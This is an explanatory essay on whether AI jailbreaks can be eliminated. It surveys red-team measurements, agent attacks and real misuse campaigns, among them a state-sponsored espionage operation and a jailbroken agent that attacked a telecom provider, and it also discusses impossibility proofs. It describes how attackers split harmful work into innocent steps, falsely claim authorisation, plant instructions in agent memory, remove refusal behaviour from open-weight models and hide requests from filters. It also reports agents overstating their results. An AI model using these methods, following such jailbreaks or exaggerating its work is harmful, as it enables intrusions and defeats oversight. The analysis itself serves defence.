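Attackers have to work harder than they used to. AISI compared two models released six months apart and found that the later one took about 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak, at least for certain kinds of malicious request. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, an AISI researcher described a rise from about ten minutes to seven hours, which is still less than a working day for one expert.

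Old jailbreaks also stop working sooner than they used to. 0DIN, a company that pays researchers for jailbreaks and sells a tool for detecting them, tests each new model against its catalogue of known techniques. Hall (2026) reports in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 130 of these techniques worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. Hall expects the Fable 5 count to rise, because testing was cut short when Anthropic suspended the model three days after its release.

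The catalogue is a fixed list, so these counts mainly measure how well Anthropic has dealt with known techniques. The number that worked fell by 88% from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5. Fable 5 also did better in Franco's more adaptive test, but by a smaller margin. Tree search and one-shot persuasion, in which a prompt gives a harmful request a plausible justification, together succeeded in 5.76% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 2.72% on Fable 5, a fall of about 53%.

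Some of that gain came from Fable 5 declining to answer. It responded to 56% of the attempts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. When Franco counted only attempts that got a response, tree search succeeded at nearly the same rate on both models, 9.7% on Fable 5 and 10.1% on Opus 4.8. An attack that gets an empty reply has still failed, so the lower overall rate is a real improvement, though it may come with more refusals of legitimate requests.

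The improvement reversed with Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026. Its attack success rate in the same two tests was 8.19%, the highest of the three models. Most of the increase came from persuasion, whose success rate rose from 0.42% on Fable 5 to 7.63% on Fable 5.1.

The size of that rise is uncertain because Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1. He argues that a stronger attacker can't explain all the results, since Fable 5.1 resisted some child-safety attacks better than Fable 5 had. A weaker argument of his is that the gap between the two Fable models on tree search disappears when unanswered attempts are left out, but his table still shows 9.7% against 12.1%. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle the question, but Franco hasn't done so.

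The results also vary greatly by subject. Cyber requests succeeded in 9.24% of attempts on Opus 4.8, 0.28% on Fable 5 and 1.17% on Fable 5.1. Requests about psychological manipulation succeeded in 45.6% of attempts on Fable 5.1. This gap fits with Anthropic's choice to reserve its strictest safeguards for a few severe harms, so an overall success rate depends heavily on the mix of requests.

Franco had five AI models from different companies judge the answers and counted a jailbreak only if four agreed. Fable 5 had the lowest jailbreak rate however many votes he required, but Fable 5.1 did worse than Opus 4.8 only when he required at least three. Nobody has checked the judgments by hand on a large scale.

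### Differences between developers

An attacker who fails with one company's model can try another's. In July 2026 FAR.AI compared the flagship models of four developers. Its testers took 67 known building blocks, such as role-plays, false claims of authority and encodings, and combined them into 1,000 random jailbreaks and 500 that experts had assembled. The requests concerned cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. *AI Security Leaderboard* gives these results for universal jailbreaks, which here need to work in only one domain:

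| Model | Developer | Found among 1,000 random combinations | Found among 500 expert combinations | Average cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0 | 0 | Lower limit only |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 0 | 0 | Lower limit only |

The difference between the two pairs is too large to be luck. Expertise also made a great difference. About 77% of the combinations that experts put together were universal against Grok 4.5, compared with about 6% of the random ones. Newer models weren't always safer here either. Experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in the earlier Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but the newer model did no better in the other domains.

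A count of zero doesn't rule out universal jailbreaks. If the 1,000 random combinations were a fair sample, finding none makes it likely that fewer than 0.3% of all possible combinations are universal jailbreaks. But the building blocks can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so there could still be about 300,000 universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, including Boundary Point Jailbreaking. It presents its test as a minimum standard and warns that passing doesn't make a model secure.

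The tests can be compared for models that more than one group examined:

| Model | Known jailbreaks that worked (0DIN) | Success per attempt, tree search and persuasion (Franco) | Universal jailbreaks (FAR.AI) | Expert attack (AISI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91 | 5.76% | 0 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 11 | 2.72% | 0 | Jailbreak within hours, extended to agentic work within days |
| GPT-5.5 | – | – | 0 | Universal jailbreak in six hours |
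| GPT-5.6 | – | – | 0 | Universal jailbreaks in every round before launch |

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks when it tested GPT-5.5, but AISI had earlier found one in six hours. OpenAI's fixes may explain part of the difference, because FAR.AI tested the model later. The methods also differed, since AISI's experts could study the model's responses and change their approach. A company choosing a model can use FAR.AI's results to rule out the weakest options, but the lack of a universal jailbreak in that test doesn't prove that a skilled attacker will fail.

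### What hours and dollars measure

An hour count gives some statistical information even when nobody finds a jailbreak. Anthropic's testers spent 1,700 hours on its newer classifiers without finding a universal one. Suppose that such testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate. If the true average were one every 570 hours, there would be only about a 5% chance of finding none in 1,700 hours:

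e^(−1,700/570) ≈ 0.05

So the average is probably longer than 570 hours, or about 14 working weeks for one person. But 95 people spending six hours each would also put in 570 hours, and a popular model can easily attract that many curious users in a weekend.

The calculation also wrongly assumes that all hours are equally productive. An AISI specialist achieves more in an hour than a casual participant, and a tester who has already broken one model may start the next with a good idea of what to try. A new method can also make an old count of hours obsolete. Nobody could have predicted from the 3,700 hours that people spent on Anthropic's early classifiers how a newer version would hold up against a later automated search that cost $330.

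Incentives also affect the hours. People in a bounty programme work for a prize and follow the programme's rules, and some may keep a good technique to themselves if they can sell it elsewhere. Anthropic organised the 1,700-hour test of its own product, while 0DIN has a commercial reason to show that jailbreaks remain a problem. Neither fact makes the results wrong, but a deployer should give more weight to findings that groups with different interests agree on. Anthropic, 0DIN and Franco all have evidence that Fable 5 is hard to break with known techniques.

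FAR.AI's $58 is the price of finding a universal jailbreak with an existing toolkit, and AISI's $330 similarly leaves out the months of research. These figures are useful for estimating what a second attacker would pay after someone has shared the tools.

Neither measure shows how much damage a jailbreak could do. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks scores four things: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. The number of hours needed to find a jailbreak mainly affects the last score. A technique that took months to discover scores zero for ease of obtaining if it stays secret, but gets the full score once someone publishes it.

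The scale has five levels, from informational to critical. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that the company had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak. Testers may still have found one at the next level down, high. This finding doesn't conflict with Franco's results for psychological manipulation, because the scale covers only cybersecurity.

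## Are agents harder to protect than chatbots?

Agents are generally harder to protect. A chatbot's safeguards can focus on one user's messages and the model's answers. With an agent, an attacker can spread a harmful project over many ordinary-looking actions, or plant instructions in material the agent reads. The agent may also cause harm before it writes a final answer that anyone can check.

### Splitting harmful work into steps

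Suppose an intruder has taken over an employee's account at the engineering firm and wants to steal client files. The office assistant would probably refuse a direct request. The intruder can instead make a series of requests, each of which an administrator might make on a normal day: list the servers the assistant can reach, check which ones run outdated software, find documents that mention passwords, test whether the passwords still work, and compress a folder for transfer.

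Long tasks are easier to block only if the individual steps look suspicious. When each step has a 90% chance of passing, about 12% of 20-step tasks get through. If splitting the task makes each step look ordinary enough to pass 99.9% of the time, that share rises to about 98%.

A monitor that reviews the whole task has a better chance of catching an attack than one that reviews each step separately. Suppose one task in 10,000 is an attack, and each step is twice as likely to occur in an attack as in honest work. After one step, the chance of an attack is about 2 in 10,000, which is too low to justify blocking anyone. But if the steps are independent, each one doubles the odds, so the chance reaches 9% after ten steps and 77% after 15.

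The attacker can respond by dividing the steps between sessions, accounts or even developers, so that no monitor sees 15 of them together. Some criminals already use models from several companies. Help Net Security's *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* (2026) describes a group that ran its attacks through models from Anthropic, xAI, Moonshot and the programming tool Cursor. Each developer could see only part of the work, though Sophos, the security company that investigated, thinks the group may have added models because it had moved from building tools to breaking into networks.

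The group also told the agents that the intrusions were authorised security tests. Talos, the threat research arm of the networking company Cisco, found that attackers mostly just claimed to have permission, and the model complied. This claim is hard to reject because real security testers ask agents to do the same things, and a model usually can't check whether a testing contract exists.

### Untrusted text in tools and memory

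Anyone who can write to a source an agent reads can attempt a prompt injection. If that source is the agent's memory, the effect may come long after the attack. Mia and colleagues describe MINJA, an attack that uses ordinary queries to plant harmful records in an agent's memory, without direct access to the memory store. The agent retrieves these records in a later session, when the current user may have asked for something harmless. Other attacks spread from agent to agent through their messages, though the demonstrations depend on particular conditions, such as agents meeting in random pairs.

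Models are vulnerable to such text because they receive instructions and data as one sequence of tokens. Developers mark which parts come from the user and which from a tool, and train the model to give tool text less authority. But the marks are also just input, and nothing in the model enforces them. The model has only learned a tendency to respect them, which unfamiliar wording can defeat. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, call this failure "instruction boundary collapse" and treat it as the main mechanism behind both prompt injection and jailbreaks.

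Database software had a similar problem called SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, so the database never treats the data as a command. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that language models don't separate instructions from data in this way, and that prompt injection may never be fully prevented the way SQL injection can be. The centre advised companies to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks.

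OpenAI took a similar view in December 2025, when describing its efforts to harden the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas. It compared prompt injection to scams and social engineering, and thought a complete solution was unlikely. These are expert judgments about current models, and they don't rule out system designs that enforce a boundary outside the model.

Developers' tests show why the number of attempts matters. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, published in November 2025, gives results on a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan. The last column shows what the rates would have been if every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success:

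| Attempts allowed | Reported attack success rate | Rate if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% |

The reported rate rises much more slowly than the independent one, so some targets must have been much harder to attack than others. A deployer can't assume that its own agent's task is among those that are hard to attack.

Newer models seem to resist attacks better. iAfrica reported a 2.3% success rate within 15 attacks on Gemini 4 Argon, which is far below the 33.6% within ten for Opus 4.5. The tests may have used different attacks and tasks, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of the progress.

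### From browser agents to a public competition

Early research found that agents often attempted harmful tasks that the same models refused in chat. In *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents* (2024), Kumar and colleagues tested models on 100 harmful tasks, both in chat and with control of a web browser. After people reworded the requests, an agent based on GPT-4o attempted 98 of the tasks, and one based on o1-preview attempted 63.

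An attempt didn't necessarily succeed, and both models are old. The results probably reflect how developers trained models to refuse at the time, mostly with example conversations. Developers have since added training in simulated working environments, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra, so these figures are weak evidence about current agents.

A larger test followed in spring 2025, when Gray Swan held a public competition with the UK's AISI. Participants attacked 22 agents in 44 scenarios modelled on real deployments. They tried to make the agents break each scenario's rules, for example by revealing private data or making a forbidden payment. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports 1.8 million attacks, of which more than 60,000 succeeded.

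That is a success rate of about 3.3% per attack. If the attacks were independent, an attacker would have about a 29% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 97% chance in 100. The organisers then built a benchmark from especially effective attacks and ran it on 19 models. Nearly all the models broke the rules for most of the target behaviours within 10 to 100 queries. Attacks that worked on one model often worked on others, and larger or more capable models were not reliably more robust.

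In the competition, agents based on leading models failed the no-bypass standard in many ordinary business settings, and attackers didn't need thousands of attempts. The competition had no matching chatbot test, so it can't show how much of the weakness came from tools.

### How much do added defences help?

Developers have improved their models' own refusals since many published defences appeared, so adding a defence may now help less. In September 2026, Mia and colleagues tested 16 defences in a common agent framework. They used two small models, Qwen3.5-4B and the older Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and compared the agent with and without each defence.

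Added defences had little room to improve security on 200 plainly worded harmful requests, because the attack success rate without them was already only 3.7% for Qwen and 2.5% for Llama. The researchers combined security, usefulness and efficiency into one score with equal weights, and the undefended agent came third out of 17 with Qwen and second with Llama. That ranking partly reflects the weights, since an agent without an added defence uses less time and computing.

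Added defences made a much larger difference against jailbreaks. The researchers ran nine jailbreak methods on 50 harmful instructions, using Llama. The table below compares the average attack success rate with the share of harmless requests that the agent refused in a separate test:

| Defence | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 8.0% |
| SafeProbing | 5.1% | 6.4% |
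| Self-Reminder | 6.4% | 22.0% |
| Paraphrase | 0.7% | 33.2% |
| Prompt Guard | 0% | 100% |

SafeProbing, which checks the model for signs of danger as it writes, looks like a real improvement. Self-Reminder, which repeats safety instructions, had a similar success rate but refused far more harmless requests. Prompt Guard's perfect score is worthless because Prompt Guard blocked everything.

Some attacks also succeeded against SafeProbing more often than average. Tree search worked 18% of the time, and an attack called AutoDAN 12%. None of the nine methods targeted this defence specifically, so an attacker who adapted to it would probably do better.

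The same study shows how misleading a safe final answer can be. It tested the Llama agent on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks that require tools. The attack, TRACE, breaks a harmful goal into smaller tasks and revises them after feedback. Under TRACE, the share of unsafe plans rose from 26% to 91%, but the attack success rate measured on final answers fell from 13.5% to 11.5%.

A defence called Self-Eval reduced the rate of unsafe final answers to zero, but 94% of the plans and 79% of the task-related tool interactions were still unsafe. A company that checked only the final answers would have concluded that the defence worked perfectly.

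An unsafe plan doesn't always cause harm, because the agent may abandon it or lack the necessary tools. Tool interactions were unsafe 75% of the time even without a jailbreak, so TRACE didn't cause most of the unsafe ones. Larger commercial models may behave differently.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic described a spying campaign that relied heavily on step-splitting. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* attributes the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. It broke into a small number of them.

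The attackers built a framework that divided each intrusion into tasks that could each pass for routine technical work, such as scanning for flaws, testing passwords and extracting data. They also told Claude that it was testing a client's defences for a legitimate security company. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. People mainly made four to six important decisions in each intrusion, such as whether to start exploiting a flaw or which data to take.

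At the peak of the campaign, the agent made thousands of requests, often several per second, which no human operator could have done. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it investigated the campaign's extent, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It also improved its classifiers and began work on detecting such attacks earlier.

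So monitoring across requests worked where checks on single requests had failed, but only after the group had broken into some of its targets. Claude's errors also hindered the group. It sometimes claimed to have found passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results. Outside researchers could do little to check Anthropic's account because the company didn't publish technical traces such as the attackers' network addresses.

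Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the method had since spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Anthropic again disrupted these attackers' operations, used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards, and shared intelligence where appropriate.

Account checks alone can miss an attacker who is using a legitimate customer's access, as one of these cases shows. Criminals stole an API key, a code that gives software access to a model, from a company they had attacked. They then used the key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

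Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models during the period that ended in August 2026. These models' stricter safeguards may have deterred attackers, but attackers may also have found the older models good enough or avoided detection.

### Repetition at machine speed

Once an attacker has persuaded an agent to cooperate, attacking each further target takes little extra human effort. In one case in the same report, AI agents did nearly all of the work when a suspected affiliate of the criminal collective ShinyHunters copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to over 40 organisations in about 34 hours.

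Agents' speed also makes an attacker's operation harder to shut down. Help Net Security's *Russian cybercriminal used jailbroken Gemini CLI to rebuild botnet infrastructure in six minutes* (2026) describes a man who claimed to be an authorised security tester and used Google's agent to control eight computers in a dental clinic. According to TrendAI, which obtained the session logs, the setup for controlling the computers fitted into three text files totalling about 5 kilobytes. If defenders took a server offline, the attacker could replace it before they had finished responding.

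Fast attacks don't always succeed, though. Help Net Security's *Chinese hacker used DeepSeek to launch autonomous cyberattacks on vulnerable servers* (2026) reports that a hacker's agent did hundreds of hours' worth of target selection in minutes, but none of its autonomous attacks succeeded. The hacker also attacked more than 460 systems by hand and broke into three. According to Unit 42, the research team that investigated, the agent revealed the operation by starting a file server in its home directory, which exposed the hacker's tools and logs.

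### Operation Snowball

A DeepSeek agent apparently had more success in a campaign that became public on 8 November 2026. Malbear Labs, a non-profit that analyses malicious software, had found the attacker's working folder unprotected on the internet. The folder contained more than 70 transcripts of an agent attacking a European telecommunications provider and 13 organisations that used its data centre and cloud services. Malbear named the campaign Operation Snowball.

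Infosecurity Magazine's *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* reports that the agent ran on DeepSeek Flash with a jailbreak prompt of about 78,000 characters. The prompt told the model to treat any refusal as a malfunction, and the transcripts contain no refusals. The Romanian broadcaster Știrile ProTV adds that the attacker's instructions made the intrusion a game, awarding up to 50 points for access to a server and 2,000 for the security platform. The agent had collected 3,725 points when Malbear found it.

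The attacker chose a range of network addresses, put three machines off limits and otherwise sent only short messages such as "Go on". The agent got in through a flaw in Cisco's BroadWorks telephone software and used older flaws to reach other systems. When security software blocked one attack, the agent tried another approach without being told to. When it couldn't use a program for hiding its traffic, it wrote a replacement.

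Anna Pham, the founder of Malbear, told the newspaper Metro that the agent did what its operator had set it up to do, so it had not gone rogue. That makes Snowball a clear case of jailbreak misuse, with the operator at fault. The safeguard that should have stopped the agent, refusal training, failed for more than two weeks.

The extent of the damage is less certain. Malbear says the transcripts show the agent extracting passwords, private keys and data from a healthcare organisation. The agent also claimed to have reached subscriber billing records and millions of patient records. Infosecurity Magazine notes that Malbear doesn't say whether it checked these claims with any victim, or whether the attacker breached all 13 organisations. Agents can exaggerate, as Claude did in the espionage campaign, so the claim about millions of patient records should be treated as unconfirmed.

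### What a developer cannot do once weights are public

DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with suitable computers can run a private copy of such an open-weight model. This removes most of the safeguards that a developer can use when the model runs only on its own servers:

| Safeguard | Model available only as a service | Private copy of an open-weight model |
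|---|---|---|
| Account checks and bans | The developer can reject or remove a user | The user needs no account with the developer |
| Safety classifiers | The developer runs them | The user can leave them out |
| Monitoring | The developer can look for patterns across requests | The developer sees no requests |
| Refusal training | An attacker needs a jailbreak | An attacker can use a jailbreak or alter the model |
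| Fixes after release | The developer can update the service | Existing copies stay unchanged |

An attacker who has a model's weights can test jailbreaks as often as their hardware allows, without the risk of losing an account. They may not even need a jailbreak. Mia and colleagues list an attack that finds and removes the pattern in a model's activations that leads it to refuse. Refusal training may stop someone who only downloads the model and types a harmful request, but it protects much less against someone who can modify their copy.

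The coverage of Operation Snowball doesn't establish whether the attacker used a private copy of DeepSeek's model or DeepSeek's online service. If the attacker used the service, DeepSeek could have detected the campaign and closed the account, as Anthropic did with GTG-1002, but the attacker could then have continued with a copy of the same model. Știrile ProTV reports that people commonly share this kind of jailbreak on sites such as GitHub, so other attackers may need little effort to repeat it.

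Strict safeguards at one company can also lead attackers to choose another company's model. In NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, an analyst at the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 says Chinese hackers want Western models but find their safeguards much harder to bypass. The hackers favour DeepSeek because it is fairly capable and cheap to run, and has few restrictions on cyberattacks. TeamT5 had not yet seen them use Moonshot's more powerful Kimi K3, and thinks the model costs them too much to run.

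Safeguards on the strongest commercial models are still useful because they force some attackers to use weaker ones. Their usefulness depends on how much more capable the protected models are than the best open-weight model an attacker can afford to run. As open-weight models improve, attacks that once required jailbreaking a leading commercial model will become possible without a jailbreak.

Potential victims therefore can't leave the problem to AI developers. Cisco had released a fix for the BroadWorks flaw in August, and the agent reached the patient database through a default password that nobody had changed. On 10 November, two days after Malbear's report, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of those under active attack, according to Amar Ujala's *दो हफ्ते तक टेलीकॉम में घुसा रहा AI एजेंट*. Installing the fix promptly and changing the password would have closed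 both routes, whichever model the attacker used.

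## Is there a proof that jailbreaks cannot be eliminated?

No proof covers every model and every defence. Researchers have proved that certain kinds of defence can't stop every jailbreak, but each proof depends on assumptions about the model, the filter or the attacker. These results count against the no-bypass standard, but they give little information about how much effort or money a bypass takes or how much harm it does.

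### A harmful component inside the model

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, start from the fact that a model learns from many sources, some polite and some hostile. They describe the model as a weighted mixture of two text generators:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P₋ is the harmful component, P₊ is the well-behaved one, and α is the weight of P₋ before the model receives a prompt. Training a model to refuse reduces α but, by assumption, not to zero.

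A prompt changes the weights. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the harmful component is in control become

α / (1 − α) × P₋(prompt) / P₊(prompt)

Each sentence that the harmful component would be more likely to generate raises these odds. Once they are high enough, the model continues the text much as the harmful component would.

Suppose α is one in a million and each sentence of the prompt supplies one nat of evidence. That means the sentence is *e* (about 2.72) times as likely to come from the harmful component, so it multiplies the odds by 2.72. The natural logarithm of a million is 13.8, so about 14 sentences bring the odds to even:

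| Sentences in the prompt | Weight of the harmful component |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 5 | 0.015% |
| 10 | 2.2% |
| 14 | 55% |
| 20 | 99.8% |

If better training made α a thousand times smaller, the attacker would need only about seven more sentences.

The general theorem scores behaviour from −1 (very bad) to 1 (very good). If each sentence supplies at least β nats on average, there is a prompt of length

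(1/β)(ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

that brings the model's average score to less than ε above the highest score the harmful component ever gets. With the numbers above and ε = 0.1, that is about 18 sentences.

Several common defences only lengthen the prompt an attacker needs. If the developer adds standing instructions to behave well, the attacker needs extra text roughly in proportion to the length of those instructions. In a conversation, the model's refusals count as evidence for the well-behaved component, so the attacker has to outweigh those too. If the developer generates 1,000 answers and picks the best, the attacker needs about seven more sentences, assuming each supplies one nat of evidence.

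Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 13B chat, an open-weight model from Meta. They trained a copy to be disagreeable and fed its text to the original, which turned disagreeable after roughly three sentences, close to what the theory predicted. They also estimated that β was about five times as large in this model as in the version without refusal training. They conjecture that refusal training may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to trigger.

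The theorem assumes that the model has a harmful component that behaves badly after every possible prompt, and that each new sentence adds evidence for that component. A small chance of a harmful sentence is not enough. Nobody has shown that commercial models contain such a component for, say, writing exploits. The guarantee also covers only the model's next sentence. One sentence can be hostile, but a working exploit may need hundreds of correct lines. The theorem also doesn't account for a separate classifier that could block the prompt or the answer.

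### Judging text by its meaning

A separate classifier also has limits. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) begins with Rice's theorem (1953), which shows that no general method can decide whether a computer program has a given kind of behaviour, provided that some programs have it and others don't.

For example, no checker can always tell whether a program will ever delete the engineering firm's files. If one could, someone could take any program that leaves the files alone and add a final line that deletes them. The new program would delete the files only if the original finishes, so the checker could tell whether the original finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell whether a program finishes.

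Models read and write programs, so a filter that judges programs by what they do faces the same problem. But Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory. The theorem also rules out only a checker that is right about every program. A cautious checker can reject everything it can't verify, though this produces many false positives.

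*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies Rice's theorem to whole AI systems that can face infinitely many situations. It also uses Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that a system could be safe even if its safety can't be proved within a given set of rules. That is a problem for anyone who wants a certificate of safety.

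Glukhov and colleagues have a second argument, which also works when inputs and outputs have a limited length:

1. The model can rewrite its answer in any reversible code that the user describes, such as shifting each letter three places.
2. The filter sees only the answer and doesn't know which codes the user can read.
3. If a text is forbidden, a coded version that the user can decode must be forbidden too.
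4. For any harmless-looking answer, some code turns a forbidden text into exactly that answer.

The filter must therefore forbid everything or permit everything. Step 4 is the weak point in practice, because it includes codes that users could construct only if they already knew the forbidden text. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker would need a general-purpose code, such as encryption, and a model that applies it without mistakes.

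The result also applies only if the filter checks the answer alone. An exchange classifier, which also checks the request, could detect the instruction to encode the answer. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that their strict result doesn't cover such filters, and they didn't consider methods that read a model's activations.

Their third argument does apply to filters that see both request and answer. In a "mosaic" attack, the user collects permitted pieces in separate conversations and assembles them afterwards. For example, a user who wants to secretly record what someone types could ask for a business email with an attachment to download, then a function that saves keystrokes to a file, and then a function that sends a file to a server. Each request has innocent uses. The Chinese state-sponsored group that misused Claude Code in 2025 split up its intrusions in much the same way.

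Even an output filter that permits only "yes" and "no" could leak a forbidden text. The user would ask whether the first bit of the text is a 1, then the second, and so on. At eight bits per character, a 1,000-character text would take 8,000 questions. But the model would have to work out the same text accurately each time, and a filter on requests could recognise the questions.

Mosaic attacks also require the user to know how the pieces fit together. Every forbidden text consists of permitted letters, but an attacker learns nothing from a list of letters. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat the matter as a security problem and use access controls and user monitoring, which computer security has long relied on when perfect detection was impossible.

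### Filters weaker than the model they guard

Developers want filters that use much less computing power than the model. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that an attacker can in principle exploit this difference.

Their main proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve. The solver starts with a number *r*, squares it *t* times in succession, and keeps only the remainder after dividing by a large number *n*. The puzzle's maker chose the two primes whose product is *n*, and can use them to find the answer faster.

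For example, suppose *r* = 2, *t* = 5 and *n* = 35. The solver squares five times, keeping the remainder after dividing by 35 each time, and gets 4, 16, 11, 16 and 11. The maker knows that 35 is 5 × 7 and can therefore reduce the exponent from 32 (2^5) to 8, and 2^8 also leaves a remainder of 11. This saves little work here but an enormous amount when *t* is in the billions. Cryptographers believe, though nobody has proved, that solvers without the primes can't speed up the work, even with many computers.

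An attacker would use the puzzle as follows:

1. Encrypt a harmful request, with the puzzle's solution as the key.
2. Hide the puzzle and the encrypted request in the wording of an innocent prompt. If "hello" and "hi" are equally likely, for example, the choice between them can carry one bit.
3. Send the prompt through the filter, which can't solve the puzzle in the time it has and sees only ordinary text.
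4. Let the model recover the puzzle, solve it, decrypt the request and carry it out.

The last step requires a very unusual model. Ball and colleagues prove that one can exist but admit that its behaviour may be contrived. An ordinary model doesn't search the wording of its prompts for puzzles. An agent with a code interpreter could solve one if told to, but the filter could then read that instruction. The theorem therefore doesn't show that filters must fail on the models companies sell today.

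The same method gives stronger results under other assumptions. If the model and the attacker share a secret key, even a filter with far more computing power can't recognise the harmful prompts. Filters on answers can also fail, because for any model, Ball and colleagues construct a second model whose harmful answers no efficient filter can distinguish from the original's answers, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. But this result requires a specially constructed measure of harm, under which nobody can easily see that an answer is harmful, whereas instructions for making a bomb are usually easier to recognise.

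Ball and colleagues conclude that filters can't guarantee safety without access to the model's architecture and weights. This is a reason to develop internal checks such as Anthropic's linear probe, though the proof doesn't show that these checks would work.

### The argument from a NIST researcher

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026) argues more broadly that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The paper appeared in the journal *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026. Apostol Vassilev works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes widely used security standards.

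NIST has promoted the paper but has not made its conclusion official guidance. NIST's catalogue lists it as a journal article with one author, not as a standard or guideline. NIST called the work a "NIST Mathematical Proof" in a news release, and the trade publication CybersecAsia reported that "NIST argues" robustness is mathematically impossible.

The proof in the preprint, Vassilev (2025), adapts the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's theorem. It concerns statements of the form "every program that outputs the prompt *x* is longer than *n*", where *x* is a prompt that the policy blocks. If a checker could verify such a statement for some very large *n*, a short program could search through all prompts and proofs until it found a verified case, then output that *x*. Writing *n* down takes little space, so this program would be much shorter than *n*, contradicting the verified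 statement. The checker therefore can never verify such a statement once *n* is large enough.

Vassilev infers that any policy will miss some adversarial prompts, but the proof doesn't establish this. The unprovable statement concerns how short a program can produce *x*, and a filter can block *x* without that information. The proof takes *x* from the prompts that the policy already blocks. A filter that rejects every prompt is a counterexample, because no harmful prompt can get past it. A valid theorem would need a further assumption, such as that the filter must let useful requests through. The preprint's version for prompts of limited length has the same gap.

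Vassilev's practical advice, which doesn't depend on the proof, is to red-team constantly, update the guardrails regularly, and prepare to limit damage and recover quickly. The aim is to meet the cost standard by making new exploits too expensive for attackers.

### From "a bypass exists" to "defence is futile"

Some writers draw much stronger conclusions from limits of this kind. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) calls a safety-critical AI system "a logical impossibility" because engineers can't list every situation it will face. That follows only if "safety-critical" requires such a list. *Impossibility Results in AI*, a 2021 survey by Brcic and Yampolskiy, reaches the narrower conclusion that results based on logical deduction rule out 100% guarantees of security. It also finds that some impossibility theorems are too specific or rest on unstated assumptions.

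A defence can be effective even if a bypass exists. For example, every file encrypted with a 128-bit key has a key that opens it, and anyone can start guessing. The file is still secure because there are about 3.4 × 10^38 possible keys, and a computer that tried a trillion a second would need about 10^19 years to try them all.

A jailbreak could in principle be just as hard to find. If the 14 sentences in the mixture example have ten words each, chosen from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10^560 possible texts. Knowing that one of them works wouldn't help an attacker who could only guess at random.

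Attackers rarely have to guess blindly, though, because a nearly successful jailbreak often shows what to change. The comparison with encryption fails here, since a nearly correct key reveals nothing about the right one. Boundary Point Jailbreaking used information from such near misses, and its queries against Anthropic's classifiers cost only $330. Wolf and colleagues also avoided a blind search by having their disagreeable copy of the model write the prompts. They prove, under an additional assumption, that most sufficiently long prompts written by the harmful component will work. An attacker can't copy a closed commercial model in this way, but could train an open-weight model to write prompts and hope that they also work on the closed one.

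Even a search that takes little compute may be easy to detect. Most of these theorems concern a filter that judges one prompt or answer, and they don't cover a developer who counts an account's flags and closes the account before the search ends. A developer can also automate its own search, as OpenAI does with GPT-Red, and fix weaknesses before attackers find them. But if an attacker searches on a private copy of an open-weight model, the target's developer has nothing to detect until the attacker uses the finished jailbreak.

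A bypass may also make the model less capable, for example because the model makes mistakes when it writes in code. But AISI's tests of GPT-5.6 suggest that defenders can't count on this.

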